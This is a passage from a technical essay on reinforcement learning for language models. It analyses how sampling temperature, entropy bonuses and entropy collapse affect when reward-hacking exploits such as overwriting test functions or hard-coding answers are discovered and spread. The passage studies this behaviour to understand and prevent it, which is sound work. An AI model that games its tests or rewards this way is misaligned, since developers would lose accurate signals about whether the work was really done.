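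The model also assumes that a sequence's copying rate does not depend on how common it is. In *Dynamics of Small Autocatalytic Reaction Networks II*, Stadler, Schnabl and colleagues dropped that assumption and studied molecules that help one another copy. They still found error thresholds, but as bifurcations, points where a small change in the mutation rate creates or destroys a steady state or changes its stability. A population near such a point can change abruptly, and its outcome can depend on its starting composition.

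Policy-gradient training depends on frequency in a similar way, because the average push on a rare exploit's logit is proportional to the exploit's probability *p*. Suppose the push is *ap* per step and competition from other behaviours lowers the logit by a constant *d* per step. The exploit then spreads if *p* starts above *d*/*a* and dwindles if it starts below. Noise that spoils half of the attempts halves *a*, so the exploit must start twice as common to spread. An established exploit could therefore survive noise that would have stopped it from spreading when it was rare.

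### The threshold for an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus has a threshold even if the sampler never makes a mistake. Suppose a policy chooses among *N* options, one of which pays Δ more than each of the others. The policy that maximises reward plus τ times entropy gives each option a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/τ), where *r* is its reward. The best option's probability is therefore

$$x = \frac{e^{\Delta/\tau}}{e^{\Delta/\tau} + N - 1}$$

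It equals one half when

$$\tau = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(N-1)}$$

Above this coefficient, the optimal policy mostly chooses inferior options because there are so many of them. With 100,000 options and an advantage of 1, the threshold is about 0.087. The next table shows how the best option's probability changes near this threshold. In the last column, the policy generates ten tokens with 100,000 possibilities each, and only one sequence earns the extra reward.

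| Coefficient relative to the threshold | 100 options | 100,000 options | Ten tokens with 100,000 options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 99.999% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 40% | 26% | 0.003% |
| 2.0 | 9% | 0.3% | nearly 0% |

The transition sharpens as the number of possible answers grows, just as it does in Eigen's model when sequences get longer. With only two options, the threshold is infinite, and the better option always keeps more than half the probability.

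For a sequence of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, the number of options is *V^L*, so the threshold is about

$$\tau = \frac{\Delta}{L \ln V}$$

Like Eigen's threshold, this one is inversely proportional to length, but it depends more strongly on the reward advantage. Doubling Δ doubles the largest coefficient at which the best answer persists, whereas Eigen's threshold depends on ln σ, which rises by only 0.69 when σ doubles.

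For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an advantage of 1, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.00009 if the objective sums the entropies at all positions. If it averages them instead, the factor *L* cancels for answers of a fixed length and the threshold is again about 0.087. That is close to the coefficient of 0.1 at which training broke down in the text games of Çağatan and Zhao, but the match may be a coincidence, because the threshold depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the code normalises them.

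The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach. A real run starts from a pretrained model that gives nonsense very little probability, and the bonus raises that probability slowly, so a coefficient above the threshold may do little damage in a short run.

### Shen's bound and the test with 100,000 actions

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, asked why entropy bonuses help in games and robotics but bring little or no gain with language models. Part of the answer is a bound on how much reward a policy can lose on a prompt when training maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. In the notation used here it is

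$$\text{reward lost} \le \frac{g^2}{2\tau C} + \tau\,(L \ln V - \ln M)$$

where *g* is the size of the gradient that remains when training stops, *L* is the maximum length of an answer and *M* is the number of best answers. *C* depends on how much probability the policy gives to even its least likely tokens.

The first part of the bound represents incomplete training. Without a bonus, the corresponding bound is proportional to *g* rather than *g*², so a bonus can improve the guarantee when the remaining gradient is small. But *C* is smaller than one divided by the number of possible partial answers, so for a language model the first part guarantees almost nothing.

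The second part is the bias that the bonus introduces by rewarding randomness. It grows with the length of the answer and the size of the vocabulary, and shrinks when there are many best answers. Shen argues that this bias affects language models most because they choose among hundreds of thousands of tokens at each step, while games and control tasks typically have action spaces and lengths in the hundreds.

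The bias term is closely related to the threshold in the preceding formulas. If *M* best answers each receive Δ more reward than all the others, the optimal policy gives them a combined probability of one half when τ(*L* ln *V* − ln *M*) is approximately Δ. At that point the bound on the loss is Δ, and the actual loss is Δ/2. Well below the threshold, the bound is much larger than the actual loss. With one best answer among 100,000 and a coefficient at half the threshold, the bound is Δ/2, but the optimal policy loses only about 0.00001Δ. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a bonus is harmful.

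Shen also ran a small experiment in which a policy chose one of 100,000 actions, each with its own logit. Between 1 and 15 actions were optimal and earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. To imitate pretraining, Shen drew the starting logits of the optimal actions and 500 others from a normal distribution with mean 1, and the rest from one with mean 0. Each step sampled 64 actions, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The entropy bonus helped when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but not when there were about five or fewer.

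This result fits the bound's prediction that a bonus is less useful when optimal actions are scarce, but it does not show a policy crossing the threshold. Shen used a grid search to choose coefficients of 0.0005 to 0.0007, more than 100 times below the threshold of about 0.087. At such coefficients, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus would choose optimal actions almost every time.

The difficulty of finding an optimal action is a more likely explanation. When there is only one, the starting policy samples it about once in 600 steps on average, compared with once in 40 steps for any of 15. The bonus does almost nothing to speed up this first discovery, because the policy starts with an entropy of about 11 nats and a typical optimal action has a probability near *e*⁻¹¹, where the bonus neither raises nor lowers an action's probability. The bonus can help later by keeping the policy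 from settling on actions that earn 0.2 before it has found one that earns 1. Shen's method, AEnt, applies the bonus only to the more likely tokens, and it did improve results when optimal actions were scarce.

A rare exploit can resemble the scarce optimal action, because it may earn the highest reward but hardly ever appear. If Shen's result carries over to exploits, an ordinary entropy bonus will help least with those that are hardest to find. However, the experiment had neither the sequences nor the shared weights of a language model.

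### Survival of the flattest

Noise can also change which of two successful strategies wins. The fastest-copying sequence takes over at a low mutation rate, but at a higher rate it can lose to a slower sequence if more of the slower sequence's mutants still copy well. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because the slower sequence sits on a broad, flat part of the fitness landscape instead of a narrow peak. Claus Wilke and four colleagues introduced the phrase in 2001 after observing the effect in competing populations of self-replicating computer programs.

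The effect follows from Eigen's formula. Take two sequences of 100 units. The first copies twice as fast as the background population, and any error removes its advantage. The second copies only 1.8 times as fast, but half of all errors leave its copying rate unchanged. Its effective fidelity is therefore about *e*^(−50*u*), compared with *e*^(−100*u*) for the first. The slower sequence wins if

$$1.8\,e^{-50u} > 2\,e^{-100u}$$

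which happens above an error rate of about 0.0021. The faster sequence could have survived alone up to 0.0069, so a more tolerant competitor displaces it at less than a third of that rate.

The same calculation applies to two exploits under sampling noise. Suppose one earns a reward of 1 and has 50 critical tokens, while another earns 0.95 and has only ten. The second has the higher average reward once ε exceeds about 0.0013. Above that threshold, a developer who measured only the reward for successful attempts would wrongly expect the first to win.

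With an entropy bonus, breadth has value even when the sampler makes no mistakes. If a strategy has *M* different versions that all earn the reward *r*, the policy can spread its probability evenly over them and gain ln *M* nats of entropy. In the optimal policy, the strategy's total probability is proportional to

$$M e^{r/\tau} = e^{(r + \tau \ln M)/\tau}$$

so having *M* versions is worth an additional reward of τ ln *M*. Here is how this plays out between a narrow exploit with 100 versions that earns 1 and a broad one with a million versions that earns 0.95, leaving other behaviours aside.

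| Entropy coefficient | Share of the narrow exploit | Share of the broad exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The two are equally common at a coefficient of about 0.0054. This calculation uses the entropy of the whole answer. If the code averages entropy over positions, this coefficient is larger by a factor equal to the answer's length.

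Overwriting a test function looks like a broad strategy, because once the function accepts any code, the model can fill in the rest of the answer in almost any way that still compiles without losing reward. An honest solution needs a correct algorithm, but it also leaves harmless choices open, such as variable names, and a longer program usually contains more of them. Whether the entropy bonus favours the exploit depends on how many rewarded answers each strategy has, which nobody appears to have measured.

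The policy also has to find those versions before it can gain from them. Choosing evenly among a million working versions of an exploit would give 13.8 nats of entropy, but a model that has learned only three of them gets 1.1 nats from choosing evenly. Since an entropy bonus is slow to raise the probability of very rare outputs, a broad exploit may gain only a small part of its advantage during an ordinary training run.

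## Choosing a rollout temperature: discovery against diluted selection

Temperature has two opposing effects on an exploit that begins with a rare choice. A higher temperature makes the model start the exploit more often but finish it correctly less often. Only finished exploits earn the reward, so what matters is the product

$$P_T(\text{success}) = P_T(\text{start}) \times (1-\varepsilon_T)^K$$

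where *K* is the number of critical tokens and ε_*T* is the error rate for each of them. The table combines the two worked examples used earlier. At *T* = 1 the rare choice has probability 0.001 and the correct version of each critical token has probability 0.9999. Every figure is an expected number per 4,096 rollouts.

| Temperature | Exploits started | Finished, 50 critical tokens | Finished, 500 critical tokens | Finished, 2,000 critical tokens |
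|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 1.2 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 1.4 | 22.3 | 19.5 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.6 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 0.8 | almost 0 |
| 2.0 | 50.7 | 10.7 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The supply of finished exploits peaks near *T* = 1.6 with 50 critical tokens, near 1.25 with 500 and near 1.1 with 2,000.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* proves that the probability of an individual rollout has at most one peak as temperature varies, because its logarithm is a concave function of 1/*T*. At that peak, the rollout's total surprise (minus the logarithm of its probability) equals the total entropy at the positions it passes through. Heating raises the probability of a token whose surprise exceeds the entropy at its position, such as a rare choice, and lowers the probability of one whose surprise is below it, such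 as a near-certain token. In the example at *T* = 1, the rare choice exceeds the entropy at its position by 6.5 nats, and each critical token falls short by about 0.00115 nats. Heating therefore makes the exploit more likely if it has fewer than about 5,700 critical tokens. An exploit that the model can write in many ways may have several peaks, because each version has its own best temperature.

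Noise also makes honest solutions fail more often, which increases the exploit's relative advantage. Suppose honest solutions have 2,000 critical tokens and earn the same reward as an exploit with 50. Raising *T* from 1 to 1.2 multiplies the number of finished exploits by 2.8 and cuts the honest success rate from 82 to 26 percent. The advantage of a lone exploit in its group, √((1 − *q*)/*q*) for an honest success rate *q*, then rises from about 0.5 to 1.7. Together these changes make the average push towards the exploit about ten times as strong, and most of that increase comes from the honest failures.

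### Optimal mutation rates in evolutionary computation

Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions by copying, mutating and selecting strings of bits, so their designers face the same trade-off. In *Error Thresholds and their Relation to Optimal Mutation Rates*, Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton tested whether the best mutation rate lies near the error threshold. They used populations of 100 strings and the Royal Staircase family of problems, in which fitness rises by one for each complete block of ones, counting from the left. For each mutation rate, they averaged over 100 runs the number of generations needed to find the all-ones string. To locate the error threshold, they started with every string at the optimum and recorded the mutation rate at which populations began to lose it within 5,000 generations.

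Search time followed a U-shaped curve as the mutation rate increased, with a flat bottom where a range of rates worked about equally well. The error threshold fell within this range. For a string of three ten-bit blocks, the threshold without recombination was about 0.035 per bit, or roughly one mutation per string. Search times varied widely between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

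The exception was a problem with a single ten-bit block, where very high mutation rates worked best. With no intermediate steps, a population has no partial progress to lose, and 100 random guesses per generation find the one target among 1,024 strings in about ten generations. A short exploit that earns reward only when complete resembles this problem, while an honest skill that training builds up gradually is more like the longer staircases, where too much mutation destroys earlier gains.

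Stronger selection lets a population tolerate more mutation. In *Optimal Mutation Rates and Selection Pressure in Genetic Algorithms*, Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton varied the expected number of copies the fittest string left, and applied a genetic algorithm to the design of an Airbus wing component, encoded in 160 bits.

| Expected copies of the fittest string | Observed threshold, mutations per string | Eigen's formula, ln σ |
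|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | about 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | about 0.1 | 0.1 |

The observed thresholds rise in the same order as the formula's but exceed them under strong selection, perhaps because some bits in the encoding are redundant. The best mutation rate on the staircase problem also rose with selection pressure. Ochoa (2000) turned these findings into a rule of thumb of one mutation per string, adjusted for selection pressure.

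In the language-model example, the supply of exploits peaks where a rollout makes 0.4 to 0.6 critical errors on average. This resembles the rule of thumb, but the reason is different. The peak depends mainly on how improbable the rare choice is compared with each error. The rare choice has a surprise of 6.9 nats and each error has 11.5, a ratio of 0.6.

Lehre and Yao (2010), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, proved that the balance can matter much more than these flat-bottomed curves suggest. In their algorithm, each of *n* bits flips with probability χ/*n*, and the fittest string leaves η copies on average. A population can then maintain about *n* ln(η)/χ ones at the start of its strings, which is equivalent to Eigen's length limit. Their test problem rewards leading ones, but its optimum lies off the path of increasing leading ones.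 A population can easily reach the optimum only while the leading ones fill a particular fraction σ of each string. It never reaches that fraction if the mutation rate is too high, and it passes it if the rate is too low.

The search is fast when η = *e*^(χσ). If σ is one half and the fittest string leaves 1.5 copies (η = 1.5), that means a mutation rate of χ = 0.81. The search is exponentially slow at rates below about 0.45 and at rates above 0.81 by any fixed margin. Lehre and Yao did not analyse the range between 0.45 and 0.81. They designed the problem to be sensitive to the mutation rate, so it isn't typical, but it shows that no single rate is best for every problem. An exploit that a model can discover only from a half-learned behaviour might be similar, since training could move past the stage at which discovery was likely.

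### Fixed temperatures in reasoning models

Experiments on language models mostly measure accuracy in mathematics. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues sampled from models at many temperatures before training them. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B had stable accuracy from *T* = 0.6 to 1.4. Accuracy fell slightly between 1.4 and 1.55 and collapsed between 1.55 and 1.7 as noisy tokens appeared. The formula (1 − ε)^*K* predicts a plateau followed by a steep drop. However, the plateau extends to much higher temperatures than in the example with 2,000 critical tokens, so Qwen3-4B must either be more certain of its critical tokens or correct many of its mistakes.

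An and colleagues recommend starting training at the temperature where accuracy just begins to decline, which was 1.4 for Qwen3-4B and 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They report that the usual settings of 0.6 and 1.0 gave worse results after training, and they attribute this to too little exploration. But they measured variety as the number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number, and that ratio can rise without the model changing its strategy. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that runs at higher temperatures discovered more kinds of solution.

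In a more detailed comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with three fixed temperatures and three adaptive methods, which the following sections explain. In the table, "Average" is the mean accuracy in percent over six benchmarks. "One of eight" is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer out of eight, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Sampling during training | 1.7B model, average | 1.7B model, one of eight | 4B model, average | 4B model, one of eight |
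|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.2 | 49.9 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 68.0 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9 | 56.1 | 38.5 | 68.4 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 68.2 |
| Hot start, cool finish | 29.4 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 68.8 |
| TAMPO | 28.3 | 59.4 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| Introspective LLM | 30.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 73.5 |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 added about two points to average accuracy, compared with the 14 or more that training added at any temperature. For the larger model, the chance of solving a problem in eight attempts hardly changed. The extra accuracy therefore seems to come from more reliably solving problems the model could already sometimes solve.

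Larger models gained even less. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TGRL*, trained Qwen3 models at fixed temperatures of 0.3 and 1.2. Average accuracy in mathematics rose with temperature, from 66.5 to 67.0 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 65.1 to 66.2 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of this small gain may come from fewer answers being cut off rather than from discovery. Late in the 14-billion-parameter runs, 16.0 percent of answers hit the length limit at *T* = 0.3, compared with 12.4 percent at *T* = 1.2.

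The temperature at which training fails depends heavily on the model. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, 1.4 was roughly the upper limit for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but An and colleagues chose it as the starting temperature for Qwen3-4B.

### Hot and cool tokens within one answer

If the rare choice and the critical tokens occur at different positions, the sampler can heat only the positions where variety is useful. Exploratory Annealed Decoding, the method that Yang and colleagues introduce in *Let It Calm*, assumes that the important choices come early. It sets the temperature of token *t* to

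$$T_t = \max\big(1 + T_{\max} - e^{t/d},\; T_{\min}\big)$$

with a starting temperature *T*_max of 1.2. The constant *d* begins at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, because answers tend to lengthen during training. By step 100, the formula gives a temperature above 1 for the first 96 tokens and reaches its minimum of 0.1 at around token 390.

Yang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. With the schedule, more problems had at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, which suggests that training preserved or discovered more solutions. But the schedule also improved majority voting in models with no further training, so some of the benefit comes from better individual answers. The advantage shrank when they sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the schedule was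 almost indistinguishable from a fixed temperature of 1.2.

Strong cooling also moved the sampler's distribution away from the one the learner was updating, so Yang and colleagues needed capped importance weights to sustain the gains on their strictest measure, the worst of 16 answers. They raised the minimum temperature to 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model because lower values could lead it to write plausible but incorrect solutions.

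This schedule could speed up one exploit and block another, depending on where each exploit's rare choice occurs. Outputs that begin with a plan to replace the tests would become more common. If the model instead writes its solution first and the choice to replace the tests comes several hundred tokens later, it would make that choice at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, an alternative with probability 0.001, against 0.95 for the most likely option, becomes about 10²⁷ times less likely, so the model would practically never choose it.

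Zhuang and colleagues instead used a higher temperature at positions where the entropy was high relative to recent tokens. Their model's average accuracy on four benchmarks reached 26.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent at a fixed temperature of 1.0 and 24.6 percent at 1.2. On the 2025 AIME, however, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell to 40.5 percent, from 51.7 and 53.3 percent at those fixed temperatures. They attribute the drop to stronger exploration, but the model solved fewer problems when given many attempts, so the method seems to have improved reliability and reduced variety on this benchmark. This method could make an exploit harder to discover if its rare choice occurs where the model is confident, since those positions receive the lower temperature.

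### Several temperatures within one group

Sampling a prompt's rollouts at different temperatures makes it possible to measure whether a higher temperature helped on that prompt. For each prompt, Lin and colleagues sampled one rollout at 0.3 and three at 1.2. They used all four to compute the mean and standard deviation for the advantages, but updated the model on only the three sampled at 1.2. They gave more credit to tokens whose probabilities changed most between the two temperatures.

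Adding these components one at a time separates more exploration from a cleaner learning signal.

| Training method | 14B model, average | 32B model, average |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts at 0.3 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| All rollouts at 1.2 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| One cold and three hot rollouts | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| The same, with credit concentrated on temperature-sensitive tokens | 69.4 | 70.2 |

Raising the temperature alone accounts for 0.5 of the smaller model's 2.9-point gain and 1.1 of the larger model's 5.1-point gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the learner used the rollouts. Results were worse when the hot rollouts used a temperature of 0.8 but remained competitive from 1.0 to 1.6. Lin and colleagues kept all rollouts hot for the first 20 steps because a cold rollout is a poor reference before the model has learned to reason reliably.

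The method would reinforce an exploit most when the model's usual answer fails. If one hot rollout finds the exploit and the other three rollouts get no reward, the exploit's advantage is 1.73. If the cold rollout solves the problem honestly, that advantage falls to 1. The extra credit for temperature-sensitive tokens could also further reinforce the choice that starts the exploit.

### Schedules that hold entropy steady

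A fixed temperature produces less variety as training makes the policy more certain. An and colleagues found that their temperature zones had moved upwards after 800 steps, so they raised the temperature at each stage to restore the original variety. They trained Qwen3-4B at 1.4, then 1.45, then 1.5, and the 7-billion-parameter model at 0.7, then 1.0, then 1.1. Raising the temperature worked better than keeping it constant.

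Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, automated the adjustment. After each step, their scheduler compares the current entropy *H* with the entropy *H*₀ of the first batch and sets

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(1 + \frac{T\,\ln(H_0/H)}{\ln V + \ln\ln V}\right)$$

where *V* is the vocabulary size. With 150,000 tokens and *T* = 1, a halving of entropy raises the temperature by about 5 percent. That is probably too little for a full correction, since Wang and colleagues had to raise the temperature by 20 percent to increase entropy by a third. But the scheduler repeats the adjustment at every step, so the corrections add up.

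Liao and colleagues trained two distilled Qwen models three times each. Average accuracy rose from 60.4 to 62.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 51.2 to 52.5 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by about two points for both. The method behind these results also gave harder problems more rollouts, which by itself should produce more correct answers on them, so the scheduler's own contribution is unclear. Towards the end of training, they lowered the entropy target by 10 percent. Lowering it by 15 or 20 percent made training unstable.

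With a scheduler of this kind, temperature remains a source of variation for longer. If the model enlarges its logits to cancel the division by *T*, entropy falls and the scheduler raises *T* again. An exploit that the model did not sample early in training is therefore more likely to appear later, although the extra randomness may change the wording of outputs rather than their strategy.

### Temperatures learned from reward

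TAMPO, the method in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, learns one temperature for the whole rollout. Without extra sampling, it calculates how likely each sampled rollout would have been at several candidate temperatures. Rollouts with a positive advantage count in favour of the temperatures that make them likely, and those with a negative advantage count against them. Zhou and colleagues' own method, Introspective LLM, sets the temperature for every token. A small network takes the model's internal state as input and outputs whether to change the temperature and, if so, the new value. Training rewards these choices in the same way as the tokens.

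The results for TAMPO conflict. It scored below a fixed temperature of 1.2 in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, but one point above it in the 14-billion-parameter experiments of Lin and colleagues. Introspective LLM has the strongest evidence of wider discovery. It scored 5.3 points higher than a fixed 1.2 on solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, but most of that gain comes from small benchmarks. The gain corresponds to three more AIME problems out of 30, two more out of 40 in another competition and five more out of 500 in a third set. The network learned to use high temperatures in uncertain reasoning and low ones for arithmetic and final answers, which varies the approach while keeping critical tokens accurate.

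TAMPO and Introspective LLM both respond to reward regardless of how the model earned it. Neither can respond to an exploit that no rollout has used, but once a rollout succeeds with one, both would reinforce the temperatures that made it likely, which could produce more exploits in the next batch. This feedback should be weak in TAMPO, because one rare choice barely affects which temperature best fits a rollout of several thousand tokens. Introspective LLM could learn to raise the temperature exactly where the exploit begins.

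### From correct answers to exploits

All of these training experiments measured correct answers, not exploits. Their results may still apply to exploits because the sampler and the update work the same way on rare exploits as on rare correct answers. A method that makes a model find more rare solutions should also make it find more rare exploits, provided that the exploits and solutions begin with choices of similar probability.

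But average accuracy is a poor measure of rare discoveries because it depends largely on problems the models already solve fairly often, where raising the temperature helps little. In the worked example, raising *T* from 0.7 to 1.2 produces about 50 times as many completed exploits with 50 critical tokens. A gain of one or two points in math accuracy doesn't rule out an effect of that size on an exploit that occurs once in 20,000 rollouts.

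Exploits with few critical tokens may also remain viable at higher temperatures than honest solutions. Between *T* = 1.1 and 1.6 in the worked example, the model samples short exploits more and more often, while a 2,000-token solution almost disappears. An exploit that works on many prompts also needs to succeed on only a few of them before training spreads it to the others. A modest rise in temperature could bring the onset of such an exploit forward by many steps, but could make little difference if the model was already sampling it in every batch.

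These differences depend on the exploit. A long exploit is as fragile as an honest program of the same length, and a hidden weakness in a single test may be much harder to find than a correct answer.

A temperature sweep that recorded both training reward and accuracy on secure tests could show whether a higher temperature made the model find an exploit sooner. If it did, reward would rise earlier while accuracy stalled or fell. Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, where the same comparison could include a count of hard-coded answers and overwritten tests.

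## Why entropy collapses once one strategy dominates

Training usually removes the variety that a high temperature or an entropy bonus adds. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models, which had only been pre-trained, on mathematics and programming. They used neither an entropy bonus nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Policy entropy fell steeply at first, then more slowly towards zero. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 update steps, and more than 90 percent of each had come by step 800.

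A simple curve fitted the relationship between the two:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

*R* is accuracy on held-out problems, *H* is policy entropy, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. According to the curve, accuracy reaches its maximum of *b* − *a* when entropy falls to zero.

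Entropy often falls as accuracy improves, but accuracy can improve without that fall. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) strengthened an entropy bonus whenever a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy fell below its starting level. The model ended with an entropy of 0.31 nats, against 0.02 under ordinary GRPO, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about the same (45.4 and 45.0 percent). Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training methods and found that they ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy. Cui and colleagues also caution that the curve they fitted to entropy and accuracy may not be universal.

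The fit also comes from tasks that Cui and colleagues selected in order to avoid reward hacking. If a task had an exploit, the training reward might rise as entropy fell, while accuracy stayed flat.

### How one update changes entropy

Suppose an update changes the logit of each token *v* at some position by a small amount Δ*z*(*v*). The resulting change in entropy is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the derivative of entropy with respect to that logit. The entropy bonus uses the same derivative:

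$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi(v)\big[\ln \pi(v) + H\big]$$

The average of ln π(*v*) under the policy is −*H*, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. Adding up the terms therefore gives a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already probable. Under softmax policy gradient, the logit of token *v* changes by Δ*z*(*v*) = ηπ(*v*)*A*(*v*), where *A*(*v*) is the average advantage after choosing *v*. Rewarding a token thus lowers entropy if its probability is above a threshold, which is again e^(−*H*), and raises entropy if its probability is below it.

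The next table applies the rule to the earlier policy with one token at 0.95 and fifty at 0.001.

| Change to one logit | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Raise the common token's logit by 0.1 | −0.033 |
| Lower the common token's logit by 0.1 | +0.033 |
| Raise one rare token's logit by 0.1 | +0.0007 |
| Lower one rare token's logit by 0.1 | −0.0007 |

A push on the common token changes entropy 50 times as much as the same push on a rare one. A few rare successes therefore do little to offset the steady reinforcement of common behaviour.

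Pretrained models tend to give correct answers higher probabilities, so rewards mostly go to behaviour that is already common. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between an action's log-probability and its advantage stayed positive throughout training and was largest on easy problems. Policy gradient also favours common behaviour when rewards are equal. If an honest solution has probability 0.3 and an exploit has probability 0.001, and both earn the same reward, the average update to the honest solution's logit is 300 times as large, so the gap between them widens.

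Yu and colleagues tested the covariance rule on 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 runs, using one model family and one run per method. The rule predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 pairs, and its median error in the size of the change was 13 percent. Because they put measured logit changes into the formula, the test supports the approximation but not the link from advantages to logits. Cui and colleagues offer some evidence for that link. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a covariance they calculated from advantages rose and fell with the speed of entropy loss.

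### What speeds up the collapse

Jin and colleagues varied the training method while keeping the starting model the same, and compared the resulting entropies.

| Training setting | Policy entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| One update per batch of rollouts | 0.118 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 |
| Wider lower clipping limit | 0.016 |
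| Tighter lower clipping limit | 0.047 |
| No clipping | 0.067 |
| Only tokens with zero or positive advantage | 0.015 |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantage | 0.884 |

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the policy. By default, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen to 1.2 times its old value, and a penalised token stops once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the upper limit at 0.0012, while a token at 0.95 can never reach it. The upper limit therefore holds back rare successes but not the most common behaviour. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented the entropy collapse. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) also identifies clipping as a significant influence on entropy.

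The number of updates per batch matters because every update after the first uses rollouts from a slightly older policy. More updates made entropy fall faster under the default limits and rise faster under the higher upper limit. Entropy also fell further when Jin and colleagues trained on fewer problems or on more similar ones.

Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse to tokens with positive advantages, based on the last two rows of the table. Rewarding a sampled token takes probability from all the others, and the sampler mostly draws common tokens, so common tokens gain. This explanation seems incomplete. With a reward of either 0 or 1, leaving out the failures is equivalent, on average, to rescaling every advantage and adding a constant, and the constant has no average effect when the rollouts come from the current policy. Training only on successes should therefore push the policy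 in the same direction as training only on failures. The large difference between them probably comes from clipping, repeated updates and chance in the samples. Clipping applies only its upper limit to successes, which restrains rare tokens' gains, and only its lower limit to failures, which protects rare tokens from large losses. *STARE* (2026) also says that the token-level causes of collapse lack a detailed theory.

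### Uncertainty rises and falls as an exploit spreads

The covariance rule also applies to whole strategies. Suppose a share *s* of rollouts uses an exploit and the rest use one other strategy. The uncertainty over strategies is

$$h(s) = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

An update that makes the exploit more likely raises this uncertainty while *s* is below one half and lowers it once *s* is above one half. If the reward is 1 for the exploit and 0 otherwise, its variance, *s*(1 − *s*), also rises until *s* reaches one half and then falls.

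| Exploit's share | Uncertainty over strategies (nats) | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 34% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 58% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Prime Intellect measured this variance within groups of rollouts as its model learned to write "silver". The variance stayed near zero at first, climbed steeply over about 20 steps as the word spread, and fell once nearly every text contained it. In every run where the model hacked the reward, the variance peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when 34 to 58 percent of texts used the word.

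Much of this agreement follows from arithmetic, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is greatest when its average is one half, and Prime Intellect defined takeoff as the point where the word's share passed one half. But the variance within groups did not have to peak there. If the model had always used the word on half of the prompts and never on the others, the overall share would have been 50 percent and the variance within every group zero. The observed peak therefore suggests that the word spread across the prompts at roughly the same time.

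Entropy over strategies can peak earlier when there are more than two. If the remaining rollouts divide evenly between solving the problem and failing, it peaks when the exploit's share is one third. The reward may also be a misleading signal when solving the problem and overwriting earn the same reward, as in the coding environment of Deng and colleagues. If 30 percent of rollouts solve the problem and overwriting gradually replaces the failures, the variance of the reward peaks when half of all rollouts pass, when only 20 percent of rollouts use overwriting.

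### Why average token entropy can miss the change

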